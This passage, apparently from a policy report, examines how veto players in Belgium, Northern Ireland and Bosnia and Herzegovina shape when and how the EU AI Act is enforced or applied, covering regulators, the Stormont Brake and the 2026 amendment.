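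Belgium therefore has little concurrent authority, which limits how far one government can act when another does not. California could pass a frontier safety law while Congress did nothing, but Flanders could not respond to federal inaction by setting up its own general regulator of AI products, because product rules are a federal matter and the AI Act fixes their content for the whole single market. At most, it could supervise AI more closely in its own schools and offices, within the limits of the act.

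The regions have much of the money for AI, while the federal government has most of the regulatory power. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, Flanders invested €153.5 million in AI in 2024, most of it in research and innovation, while the federal AI Fund gets about €3 million a year. Each region runs its own AI programme. A national plan from 2022 sets out shared aims, an advisory committee brings federal and regional officials together, and the federal economy ministry was coordinating work on the AI Act at the time of the report. These arrangements promote AI and spread skills, but they give no one the power to order a company to withdraw a product.

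### Ways to hold up a decision

Belgium's safeguards for minorities differ mainly in what happens when the parties fail to agree.

| Procedure | Who can use it | Effect | Default if nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | A parliament, by a three-quarters vote, against a bill in another parliament | Suspends the bill for up to 120 days | The bill proceeds |
| Alarm bell | Three-quarters of a language group in a federal chamber | Suspends the bill while the cabinet gives an opinion within 30 days | The chamber votes, if the coalition survives |
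| Concertation Committee | Any of the governments | Ministers look for a consensus | Each government keeps its own policy |
| Treaty that touches regional or community powers | Every parliament concerned, by withholding consent | Belgium cannot ratify | No treaty for Belgium |

A parliament can declare a conflict of interest if it considers that a bill in another parliament would seriously harm its interests. The two sides then have 60 days to talk. If they don't reach an agreement, the Senate has 30 days to give an opinion and the Concertation Committee has another 30 to find a consensus. After that the bill can go ahead, so one parliament can delay a measure but cannot block it.

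Several parliaments acting in turn can delay a bill for longer. In November 2007 Flemish parties in the federal parliament pushed a bill through committee to split Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district in which French speakers in the Flemish suburbs could vote for Brussels politicians. Over the next two years four French- and German-speaking assemblies declared a conflict of interest, one after another. The bill had still not reached a final vote when the government fell over the issue in April 2010. Parliament split the district in 2012 as part of a larger bargain that included concessions to French speakers.

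The alarm bell procedure protects a language group within the federal parliament. French speakers, a minority there, can declare that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The bill then goes to the federal cabinet, which must have equal numbers of French- and Dutch-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister. Members of parliament have very rarely used the procedure. A cabinet that cannot agree on an opinion will probably break up, so coalition parties have a strong reason to settle disputes before anyone invokes it.

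The Concertation Committee, which took Belgium's pandemic decisions from October 2020, has twelve ministers, half of them federal and half from the regions and communities. It decides by consensus, which makes every government in it a veto player. Belgium's governments must also agree on a position before the country votes in the EU on matters that concern several of them, and if they cannot, Belgium abstains. When the Council decides by qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council adopted the AI Act by qualified majority, so neither Belgium nor any of its regions could veto it.

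### Wallonia and the trade agreement with Canada

Treaties can give a region far more power. Belgian regions and communities conduct foreign relations in their own fields. When a treaty covers both federal and regional subjects, the federal government therefore needs the other governments' authorisation to sign it, and every parliament concerned must consent before Belgium can ratify it.

In 2014 the EU and Canada finished negotiating a trade agreement, CETA. In July 2016 the European Commission proposed that the member states sign and ratify it alongside the EU, so a single state could stop it. Wallonia's parliament had already objected that April, worried about competition for farmers, public services, and above all the special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. On 14 October it voted 46 to 16 against letting the federal government sign. Every other member state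 was ready or nearly ready to go ahead.

The Canadian trade minister, Chrystia Freeland, walked out of talks with the Walloon government on 21 October. The summit planned for 27 October did not take place, but Belgium's governments reached a deal that day. The Walloon parliament approved it on 28 October by 58 votes to 5, and the EU and Canada signed two days later.

Wallonia has about 3.6 million people, less than 1% of the EU's population at the time. It could hold up the agreement because unanimity rules applied at two levels, so the EU needed Belgium's consent and Belgium needed Wallonia's. Counting only national governments would therefore have missed one of the veto players. Any AI treaty that covered research, education or economic policy could meet the same obstacle, though this is untested.

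The Walloons left the main agreement unchanged, but they obtained a Belgian declaration, alongside an interpretive text that the EU and Canada had drawn up, and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investor tribunals were lawful. The court found in April 2019 that they were. Supporters of the veto can fairly say that it forced a legal check that larger governments had not asked for, while critics can say that it put at risk an agreement affecting some 500 million people for a few pages of clarification. Both are right about what happened and disagree mainly about how much a region's consent should count.

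The delay to the signing was also short, about three days past the planned summit, because Wallonia preferred a clarified agreement to none. Its veto would have been much harder to overcome if it had opposed the agreement in any form. The EU later avoided such vetoes by putting investment protection into separate agreements, which let it conclude main trade agreements, such as the one with Singapore, without the approval of national and regional parliaments.

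### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without approval from national parliaments. But regulators need legal powers to enter premises, demand documents and impose fines, and member states have to grant these powers in their own law.

The act separates models from systems. A model is the trained program, such as the one underlying a chatbot, and a system is a product built with it. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Its powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 include evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

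National authorities supervise most other systems. They are of three kinds, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used website on the act, explains:

- Market surveillance authorities check systems on the market and punish violations. A state may name several, but one of them must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other countries.
- Notifying authorities approve and monitor the private bodies that certify certain high-risk systems before sale.
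- Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection agencies, can demand the documents that the act requires for high-risk systems.

Market surveillance authorities have the broadest powers of the three. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can obtain data sets and source code, order corrections, impose penalties and take complaints from anyone. They must also inform the Commission and the other member states about the measures they take, so a danger found in one country should become known to the rest.

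Two other bodies connect the EU and national levels. Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities act consistently. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) notes that this representative must have the power to coordinate authorities at home, which is difficult in Belgium. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and national authorities can ask it for help. This gives small countries some access to expertise they could not afford to hire.

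This arrangement largely protects the supervision of frontier models from Belgian politics. The AI Office could inspect a model from OpenAI or Google even if the Belgian parliament never passed its implementing law. The delay affects people exposed to more ordinary uses of AI, such as those rejected by an employer's software or targeted with fake nude pictures made in an app.

### What Belgium has done so far

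The federal coalition agreement for 2025–2029 chose the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications (BIPT), the telecoms regulator, as the main market surveillance authority. The agreement is a political promise and gives BIPT no legal powers. In *AI laws and regulation in Belgium*, the law firm CMS reasonably describes the institute as having "emerged" as the authority.

On 1 December 2026, the day before a new EU ban on apps that produce fake nude images took effect, the office of the digital minister, Vanessa Matz, still described BIPT only as the likely lead authority, with other bodies covering particular sectors. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), Matz said this sector-based approach required more legal work because several authorities had to be formally appointed. She said Belgium had told the Commission about the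 planned structure and had set money aside for BIPT. The federal Chamber of Representatives still had to approve the draft law and had set no date for the vote.

Belgium has chosen a regulator, found a budget and written a bill, but it has no law that appoints the market surveillance and notifying authorities, gives them powers under the AI Act and divides the work among the sectors.

By June 2026 every member state had named its fundamental rights bodies. This was easy because governments only had to list existing agencies that already had their own powers. CMS counts 21 of these bodies in Belgium, and the Future of Life Institute found 20 on the Commission's list. The lists reflect how countries divide authority. Belgium, Germany and Spain each have about 20 entries and Austria has 19, while no other member state has more than 14 and the rest average about six. Belgium, Germany and Austria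 are federations, and Spain gives its regions wide powers.

Belgium's 21 rights bodies can do little at present. Most of the documents they can request do not have to exist until the high-risk rules apply. If the documents are inadequate, a rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system, but Belgium has no such authority.

It is less clear whether the regions and communities must also agree to the new arrangements. The Brussels Times mentions only the vote in the Chamber, which suggests that the government treats the bill as a federal matter. But a federal law alone was not enough for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the communities regulate broadcasting. According to a bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the federal state and the three communities signed a cooperation agreement to implement parts of the act together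 on 13 February 2024, four days before it became fully applicable. Such an agreement binds everyone who signs it and must be approved by the parliaments concerned, so it adds veto players that an ordinary federal law does not have.

The AI Act also covers matters that belong to the communities, since it regulates software that marks exams and requires labels on some AI-generated media. It covers job placement too, which belongs to the regions. According to a later Belgian Chamber of Representatives document on BIPT's tasks for 2026, BIPT is the main federal supervisor of the digital world, but other authorities may share responsibility for media matters. The Council of State urged a cooperation agreement on health crises in 2006 and could recommend one for the AI Act as well.

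Such agreements are possible when the governments feel enough pressure. Belga's *Belgium's various governments to cooperate more closely on budgetary policy* describes one in which all of them accepted binding spending limits. A government that breaks its limit must freeze spending and bear any resulting EU sanction. The pressure came from the EU, which judges Belgium's budget as a whole. The Commission could apply some pressure on AI too, since it may start infringement proceedings against a state that has not designated an authority under the AI Act.

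### Whether federalism explains the delay

Nearly every member state was late. Pinto found that one week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authorities. The Commission had published contact points for seven countries by mid-September 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*) and for eight by March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

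The table combines the Future of Life Institute's survey of 17 June 2026 with a press release from the Greens (Grüne, 2026). In the press release, Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, said on 25 November that only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority to enforce the ban on fake nudes.

| | Market surveillance and notifying authorities named by 2 August 2025 | Late, but complete by June 2026 | Incomplete in June, some authority by 25 November 2026 | No authority by 25 November 2026 |
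|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal (3) | None | None | Germany | Austria, Belgium |
| Unitary (24) | Cyprus, Denmark, Lithuania | Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Slovenia | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden | Croatia |

A few entries are uncertain. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not named a national supervisor for the rules then taking effect, perhaps because the first law covered only part of the act. Cyprus and Lithuania were on the Commission's list in September 2025 and probably met the deadline. Malta's authorities had announced their own roles before the deadline, but the government had published no formal decision. The fourth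 column relies on the politicians' statement and may be too favourable to some countries.

Even so, federations did worse. None of the three met the deadline, and two of the three countries in the final column are federations. A random draw of three countries from the 27 would include at least two federations only about one time in forty (73 of the 2,925 possible combinations), or about one time in twenty if Spain counts as a federation. Chance is therefore not a very good explanation, but with only three federations, the pattern could easily have a cause unrelated to federalism.

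Slow government formation is one possible explanation for the delay. Belgium voted in June 2024 and had no new government until February 2025, so a caretaker cabinet was in office for half of the year between the act's entry into force and the deadline. Austria took from September 2024 to March 2025 to form a coalition. Germany's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the next government took office in May 2025. All three federations lost much of their preparation time. Party coalitions are veto players too, but they would exist even if these countries had no regions. Government formation explains a late start better than any delay remaining in December 2026, when Belgium's government had been in office for 22 months.

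Germany is the clearest case for judging whether regional governments caused delay. The federal cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, eighteen months after the AI Act entered into force. The bill then went to the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, where the Länder sit, and the law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The stage at which the Länder could formally obstruct the law lasted less than six months, about a third of the time the federal government took to produce the bill.

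Germany also avoided negotiating over a common supervisor. According to *Germany's AI implementation act* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026), the draft left AI used by the Länder's own public bodies, such as police forces, courts and welfare offices, to authorities under Land law. The constitution required this division, which made the federal law easier to pass but may leave a company that sells to public bodies dealing with several regulators.

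Some unitary states were also late in implementing the Act, even though they have no regional vetoes. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, and the country's Council of State (Conseil d'État, 2026) was still issuing an opinion on it on 10 July 2026. France planned to spread supervision among existing regulators, with its consumer protection directorate as coordinator, but in June 2026 this was only a legislative proposal. Ireland named 15 authorities about six weeks after the deadline.

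Ireland may have moved quickly partly because a minister could make the appointments by statutory instrument, without a new act of parliament. Hungary made its appointments by government decree. Cullen International (2026) surveyed 19 countries in April and found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law, while another nine had proposals. Where a country needs a full law, the bill has to compete with other legislation. Whether it needs one depends on national legal traditions and doesn't follow from federalism. Unitary France took that route, as did Belgium and Germany.

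Matz's explanation, that a sector-based system needs more legal work, is plausible but incomplete. Most countries chose such a system. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classifies 67% of the countries it maps as "federated". The label refers to dividing the work among sectoral regulators, not among regions. The study counts Belgium as centralised under BIPT, which shows how loose these categories are. Finland also spread the work across existing agencies, and its law took effect on 1 January 2026. Ireland finished in September 2025 despite having fifteen authorities.

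Limited staff and money may matter too. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that member states were struggling with capacity and their differing regulatory structures. Belgium has budgeted money, but the bill would still have to pass before BIPT could use its new powers.

The EU's Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices and cloud services, is a useful comparison. It began to apply in September 2025. The Belgian Council of Ministers' *Mise en œuvre du règlement européen sur les données* (2026) announced on 27 March 2026 that the federal cabinet had approved a preliminary draft law giving BIPT the necessary powers. Belgium therefore took the first formal step more than six months late, even though it was giving the job to a single federal regulator. This points to slow work inside the federal government rather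 than disagreement with the regions.

Matz also did not say that a region, a community or a language group had objected, and no veto player is known to have held up the bill, though there may have been quiet objections during the drafting. The structure of the state probably still slowed the bill by giving officials more boundaries between authorities to respect. The communities' part in the Digital Services Act shows that this burden is real, but Finland and Ireland show that a long list of authorities need not cause such a long delay.

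### The July 2026 amendment

The lateness of so many countries helped change the act. Its obligations for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Businesses had been asking for a delay, and in September 2025 former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for a pause while the EU assessed the drawbacks, as Kroet reported. The Commission proposed an amendment that November. Parliament backed it in June 2026, the Council at the end of that month, and the official journal published it on 24 July, nine days before the original rules would have applied.

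The amendment moved the start for these uses to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved the start to 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The preamble to the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and member states were late in setting up supervision and certification. Together these delays had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected.

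Legislators needed about eight months to postpone the rules. Scharpf's joint-decision trap, which would predict a much slower correction, did not apply because the Council could decide by qualified majority. But easy correction can also loosen rules. A government that did nothing for a year has now seen the rules it should have been enforcing postponed by sixteen months, and it may expect the same next time. This risk is easy to overstate, since the missing standards would have been a reason for delay even if every country had appointed its regulators on time.

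The same amendment that relaxed part of the act also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It took effect on 2 December 2026, when Belgium had nobody to enforce it.

Applying the ban will take some expertise. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly makes them. According to the regulation's preamble, the safeguards should match the most advanced measures and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the risk. A regulator must therefore know what good safeguards look like and test whether a product has them.

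Suppose a small company offers an undressing app to people in Belgium, using an image model that someone else trained. The AI Office would probably have no jurisdiction over the app, because the company did not build the model. BIPT has no powers over it under the AI Act. A Dutch regulator could order the app off the market in the Netherlands and inform other national regulators, but nobody in Belgium could respond with an equivalent order. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* mentions that victims can go to court themselves, but they would have to find the company first and pay for the case.

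The Commission provides a partial backup through the platforms. On the first day of the ban, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they kept such apps off their services. If an app store removes an app, people in Belgium benefit even though their own government has not acted. This works only for apps that depend on a large platform, and a request for information is only a first step.

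The 81 members of the European Parliament who prompted the press release had written to the Commission, asking it to investigate from the first day without waiting for complaints and to threaten infringement proceedings against states that had still named no authority. Such proceedings usually take years, so they are mainly useful as a threat, and Belgium already has a bill that would satisfy the demand if the Chamber found time to pass it. The bans on other practices, such as AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, have applied since February 2025, and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2026. The larger set of duties, on recruitment, education and credit, will follow in December 2027, which gives the Chamber a year to vote before the gap becomes much wider.

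## Northern Ireland: cross-community consent and the EU AI Act

Belgium must enforce the AI Act but has not yet given a regulator the powers to do so. In Northern Ireland, which left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom in 2020, it was unclear for more than two years whether most of the act applied. The answer depended on the EU, the British government and, to a limited extent, the Northern Ireland Assembly, where two rival communities can each block certain decisions.

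### Power-sharing at Stormont

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended thirty years of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the UK, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. It created an Assembly, which now has 90 members (MLAs) and meets at Stormont in Belfast. Each MLA registers as unionist, nationalist or "other". The First Minister and deputy First Minister, in practice one unionist and one nationalist, hold office jointly, and if one resigns the other loses office too.

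Some motions need cross-community support. They can pass with a majority of those voting, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or with 60% of those voting, including at least 40% of each community. Suppose 35 nationalists, 33 unionists and 17 others vote. If all the nationalists and others are in favour, the motion has 52 of 85 votes, or 61%, but it still fails unless at least 14 unionists support it.

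Any 30 MLAs from at least two parties can also impose this test on an ordinary vote by signing a "petition of concern". The *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) from Slugger O'Toole, a Northern Irish politics website, reports that the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the largest unionist party, tabled such a petition against a bill on Irish-language education.

Northern Ireland's institutions have broken down repeatedly, leaving it without a functioning government from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024, when the DUP boycotted them over the trade rules described below. The British government can step in when local ministers fail to agree, which nobody can do in Belgium. In November 2026 the Northern Ireland Secretary, Sir Chris Bryant, warned that he might have to set the region's budget himself, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026).

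### Why some EU law still applies

Brexit turned the open border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland into an edge of the EU's single market. Neither the UK nor the EU wanted inspections there, partly to protect the peace. They agreed that Northern Ireland would keep following EU rules on goods, and that goods arriving from Great Britain would be checked. Unionists objected to a trade border inside their own country, and to laws made by EU institutions in which Northern Ireland has no elected members.

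The Windsor Framework, agreed in February 2023, reduced the checks and gave the Assembly a role in deciding which EU laws apply. A Joint Committee of the EU and the UK oversees the framework, which lists those laws in an annex. The Assembly also votes periodically, by simple majority, on whether to keep the main trading rules. It voted to keep them in December 2024 against unionist opposition, which led to an independent review by Lord Murphy, a former Northern Ireland Secretary. The government responded to the review a year later (UK Parliament's *Government response to Independent Review* (2025)). The Assembly can therefore renew the trading rules without unionist votes, although it needs some unionist votes to approve a new EU law.

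### Opposite defaults

When the EU amends or replaces a law on the list, the new version applies in Northern Ireland automatically. Under a procedure called the Stormont Brake, at least 30 MLAs from two or more parties can ask the British government to stop the change within two months of the EU publishing it. The government must be satisfied that the new version differs significantly from the old one and would have a significant and lasting impact specific to everyday life in Northern Ireland. If the government accepts the request, it notifies the EU, and two weeks later the new version stops applying and the old one remains in force.

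A law on a subject the list does not yet cover must be added by a decision of the Joint Committee, which requires British consent. The *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, as amended in 2024, bars ministers from consenting unless the Assembly has passed an "applicability motion" with cross-community support. For the first two weeks after the government notifies the Assembly, only the First Minister and deputy First Minister, acting together, can table the motion. After that, any member can. The Assembly must pass the motion within five weeks of the notification unless a minister extends the deadline.

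| | Amended or replaced EU law | New EU law |
|---|---|---|
| If the Assembly does nothing | The law applies | The law does not apply, unless a minister uses an exception |
| What MLAs can do | 30 of them, from at least two parties, can request the Brake | Pass a motion with cross-community support |
| Who decides in the end | The British government | The British government and the EU together |
| If the objection succeeds | The old version stays in force | Nothing is added to the list |

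The statute lets a minister consent to a new law without a motion in "exceptional circumstances", which include periods when Northern Ireland has no First Minister and deputy First Minister. A party therefore cannot keep out new EU laws simply by bringing down the government at Stormont. The minister can also consent without a motion if the law "would not create a new regulatory border" between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, meaning it would not materially divert trade or impair the free flow of goods. In both cases the minister must first explain the decision to the British Parliament.

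If the UK refuses a new law and does not reach a decision with the EU within a reasonable time, the EU may take "appropriate remedial measures", according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Applicability Motions*.

### The motion that its own sponsors voted down

The first applicability motion, in March 2024, concerned an EU rule that protects the names of craft products tied to a place, such as Murano glass. The DUP tabled the motion and then voted against it. The party could have done nothing, because the rule could not apply without a motion unless a minister used an exception. DUP spokesman Jonathan Buckley said others could use the Assembly's silence to press London to abandon cross-community consent, according to McCambridge's *Motion on extension of EU law to Northern Ireland defeated at Stormont*.

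The motion fell because unionists voted against it. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, called the debate a "sham fight". The smaller nationalist party, the SDLP, thought the rule would help craft producers and said it would ask the Joint Committee to let the rule apply.

Thirteen months later the British government applied the rule anyway. The minister responsible, Nick Thomas-Symonds, had concluded that the rule would not impair or divert trade with Great Britain, according to BBC News' *EU rule to apply in NI despite unionist opposition*. In January 2026 the government used the same exception for another new EU law (Parallel Parliament, *Windsor Framework Decision*, 2026).

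Requests for the Brake have been no more successful. Early in 2025 the government refused one about the labelling and packaging of chemicals. In November 2026, 34 MLAs asked it to stop a reform of EU customs law. The Assembly Speaker's list of signatories (Poots, 2026) has 25 from the DUP, seven from the Ulster Unionist Party, one from the smaller Traditional Unionist Voice and one independent. The request needed 30 signatures, so the DUP could not have made it without the Ulster Unionists.

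In *Letter from the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland*, Bryant (2026) accepted that the signatories had met every procedural condition, including the requirement to use the Brake only as a last resort, but refused because not all the substantive conditions had been met. In *Stormont Brake*, his statement to Parliament, Bryant (2026) argued that the reform would simplify customs for traders by letting them submit information in one place.

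In these three disputes unionists could delay an EU law or force ministers to give reasons, but they could not block it. In Tsebelis's terms, the Assembly is a veto player only when the British government lets it be one. The government judges whether the conditions are met and has its own interest in good relations with the EU. This makes the arrangement less likely to paralyse policy than one would expect from its voting rules, and it is also why unionists regard the safeguards as hollow.

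### How the AI Act was split in two

In a February paper, OpenUK (2025), which represents the British open-source technology sector, set out how the AI Act's treatment would depend on whether it counted as a replacement or a new law. A replacement would apply unless the Brake stopped it, whereas the Joint Committee would have to discuss a new law.

Most of the EU AI Act creates new rules, but a few articles amend older laws listed in the Windsor Framework. The British government identified six of these, Articles 103 to 107 and Article 109, which require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment, railways and cars. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the Assembly's scrutiny committee received notice of them on 18 July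 2024 and decided a week later not to hold an inquiry. No MLAs requested the Stormont Brake by the 29 August deadline, so the six articles applied by default.

The rest of the act needed British consent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Clark (2025) said that the EU had proposed in 2025 to add it to the list "to a limited extent". The EU may have left parts out because the framework deals with goods, while the act also covers services and public authorities. In April 2025 the British government declined to let the act apply automatically and opened a formal exchange of views with the EU. Thomas-Symonds called the rules complex and noted that politicians at Westminster and Stormont had shown an interest in them.

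The exchange was slow, and a committee of officials was still holding it in December 2025 (*Specialised Committee on the Implementation of the Windsor Framework joint statement* (2025)). In March 2026 another technology minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the EU's proposal in the same words Clark had used ten months earlier. The officials finished it in May, according to the *Joint statement following the meeting of the specialised committee* (2026).

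### The August 2026 inquiry

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, while the larger question was still open. Most of the amendment, including the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems, had no automatic effect in Northern Ireland because the AI Act was not on the Windsor list. However, Article 3 of the amendment changed the EU's Machinery Regulation, which does apply there. The article requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, so that manufacturers do not face overlapping obligations.

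This time the scrutiny committee did hold an inquiry, although its legal advice was that the change did not differ significantly from the existing law. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reports that the committee took evidence from the region's economy department and the British government, and ran a public survey from 6 to 16 August. Nobody answered the survey, though the UK's data protection regulator sent an email. The lack of responses is poor evidence that businesses had no concerns, since the survey ran for only ten days in the holiday season, but the two-month limit for the Brake left little time for a longer one.

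On 27 August the committee concluded that the amendment met neither of the main conditions for the Brake. It also decided that only a negative impact counts as significant. That reading makes sense for a procedure meant to keep harmful laws out, but it leaves the committee to judge whether a change is harmful, and unionists and nationalists may disagree about that. Thirty MLAs could still have requested the Brake, but with little chance of success, since the British government applies the same conditions.

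### The decision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Joint Committee adopted a decision on AI. Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) describes it as adding a newly adopted EU act to the Windsor list. Joint Committee decisions bind the EU and the UK and have the same legal force as the Brexit withdrawal agreement, according to the preamble to a forced labour decision adopted the same day (Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee's *Decision No 4/2026* (2026)). The forced labour decision left out one article of the law it added. The AI decision probably leaves out much more, because the EU had proposed applying the act only to a limited extent.

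Under British law the minister needed either a cross-community motion or one of the exceptions. A motion would have required support from at least 40% of the unionists voting, and five days earlier 34 unionist MLAs had tried to stop another EU law. The minister therefore more probably used an exception, on the view that the AI rules would create no new regulatory border.

Almost 28 months passed between the publication of the AI Act and this decision. The case is weak evidence that power-sharing delays AI regulation, because the British government chose to open the exchange of views and the officials who held it took about a year. Unionist opposition may have made ministers more cautious. The delay mattered less than it might have, since the EU's main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

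The same meeting left out the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for connected devices and software. The co-chairs agreed to "examine all possibilities" for keeping the framework working, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026), which echoes the treaty's wording for cases where the two sides have not agreed. If the act applied in Belfast, a British maker of smart doorbells would have to redesign them to sell there, so a minister may find it harder to claim that the act creates no new border.

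Adding the AI Act to the list also changes the default for later EU amendments to the parts that now apply. These amendments will count as replacements and take effect in Northern Ireland unless the British government accepts a request for the Brake. If the EU tightens or loosens these rules, as it did in July, and the Assembly does nothing, the change will apply.

### Unionist, nationalist and business arguments

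Unionists argue that Northern Ireland should not have to follow laws its voters had no part in making, and that the Good Friday Agreement requires both communities to support contentious decisions. Doug Beattie, then leader of the Ulster Unionists, objected in 2024 that nobody had properly scrutinised the craft rule. Unionists also object to the effects on trade, and the DUP warned in November 2026 that the customs reform would raise costs and add barriers between Northern Ireland and Great Britain (Love Ballymena's *DUP seeks to trigger Stormont Brake over new EU customs rules* (2026)).

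Nationalists value the open land border and access to both the British and EU markets, which Sinn Féin called the region's key selling point for investors. The Alliance Party, which is neither nationalist nor unionist, agrees. Its deputy leader, Eóin Tennyson, called the November request a stunt that fuelled uncertainty and discouraged investment (4ni, *Tennyson Labels DUP Move To Invoke Stormont Brake A Stunt*, 2026). As evidence of consent, these parties can cite the Assembly majority that voted in 2024 to keep the arrangements. The main dispute is whether that majority is enough, because London is responsible for customs and international relations, and the Assembly decides few such matters under any voting rule.

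The AI Act's status in Northern Ireland matters less to businesses than the political argument over it suggests. In Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, the lawyer Barry Scannell warns that firms there would probably face stricter rules than firms elsewhere in the UK. But he also calls the act's addition "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" commercially, since a company that wants to sell AI products in the EU has to comply anyway. *Emerging AI laws and regulations*, by the Belfast law firm Tughans, adds that the act can reach companies that use AI within the EU, and that suppliers to EU businesses may have to comply under their contracts.

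### A difference at the land border or at the Irish Sea

As long as the EU and Great Britain regulate AI differently, Northern Ireland's rules will differ from those of either the Republic or Great Britain. The table assumes that the relevant parts of the act cover the product.

| Company | If the AI Act does not apply in Northern Ireland | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Belfast firm selling only in the UK | Follows British rules | Must also meet the act's requirements |
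| Belfast firm selling in Dublin | Must meet the act's requirements for its sales there | The same requirements apply at home |
| Birmingham firm selling in Belfast | Follows British rules on AI | Must meet the act's requirements or stop selling there |
| Dublin firm selling in Belfast | Has to check a second set of rules | Can sell the same product under the same rules |

Most of the burden therefore falls on companies that trade only within the UK. Northern Ireland has under 2 million people, about 3% of the UK population, so a small British supplier might decide the market is not worth the paperwork. Customers there would then have fewer products to choose from or would buy more from the Republic, which is the diversion of trade that the statute mentions.

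If the act did not apply, the problem would move to the land border. A machine with an AI safety component could be legal in Newry and illegal across the border in Dundalk, and nobody would inspect it on the way. The EU would have to rely on regulators in the Republic to find it after sale. Software complicates both cases because customers can download it without a border check.

The act would probably affect a firm that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model more than the model's developer, since it already covers the models that frontier developers sell in the EU. Great Britain could remove the difference between its rules and Northern Ireland's by adopting the EU's, and the UK government is negotiating something similar for food. But ministers have said they want their own "proportionate" approach to AI that supports growth.

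Stormont has more control over how its own departments use AI. In August 2026 it opened a consultation on a draft strategy that sets out eight principles for the public sector and provides for human oversight, a governance board and inventories of AI projects (MLex's *Northern Ireland's draft AI strategy calls for guardrails, public services adoption* (2026)). No EU law or British minister blocks the strategy, but the same power-sharing government that could not agree on a budget in November would have to adopt it.

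## Bosnia and Herzegovina: AI policy under entity and ethnic vetoes

Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats can each block laws in the state parliament of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Only the High Representative, a foreign diplomat, can overrule them, whereas in Northern Ireland the British government can decide when unionists and nationalists cannot agree. Bosnia and Herzegovina has no AI law, but vetoes cannot be the direct cause, because there seems to have been no bill to veto.

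### The constitution agreed at Dayton

The war of 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people. The peace agreement that ended it, negotiated at Dayton, Ohio, contains the country's constitution as an annex. Two "entities" make up most of the country: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where most are Bosniaks or Croats. Brčko, a northern district that both sides claimed, has governed itself since 2000. The Federation also has ten cantons, each with its own constitution and government. Including the national government, there are fourteen governments for the 3.5 million people counted in the 2013 census.

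The state has a short list of powers, including foreign policy, foreign trade, customs and shared communications facilities. Everything else belongs to the entities, and the OECD's *The SME Policy Index 2026 scoring model for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) lists health, education and police among their responsibilities. The state can take on more powers if the entities agree, or if it needs them to preserve the country's sovereignty.

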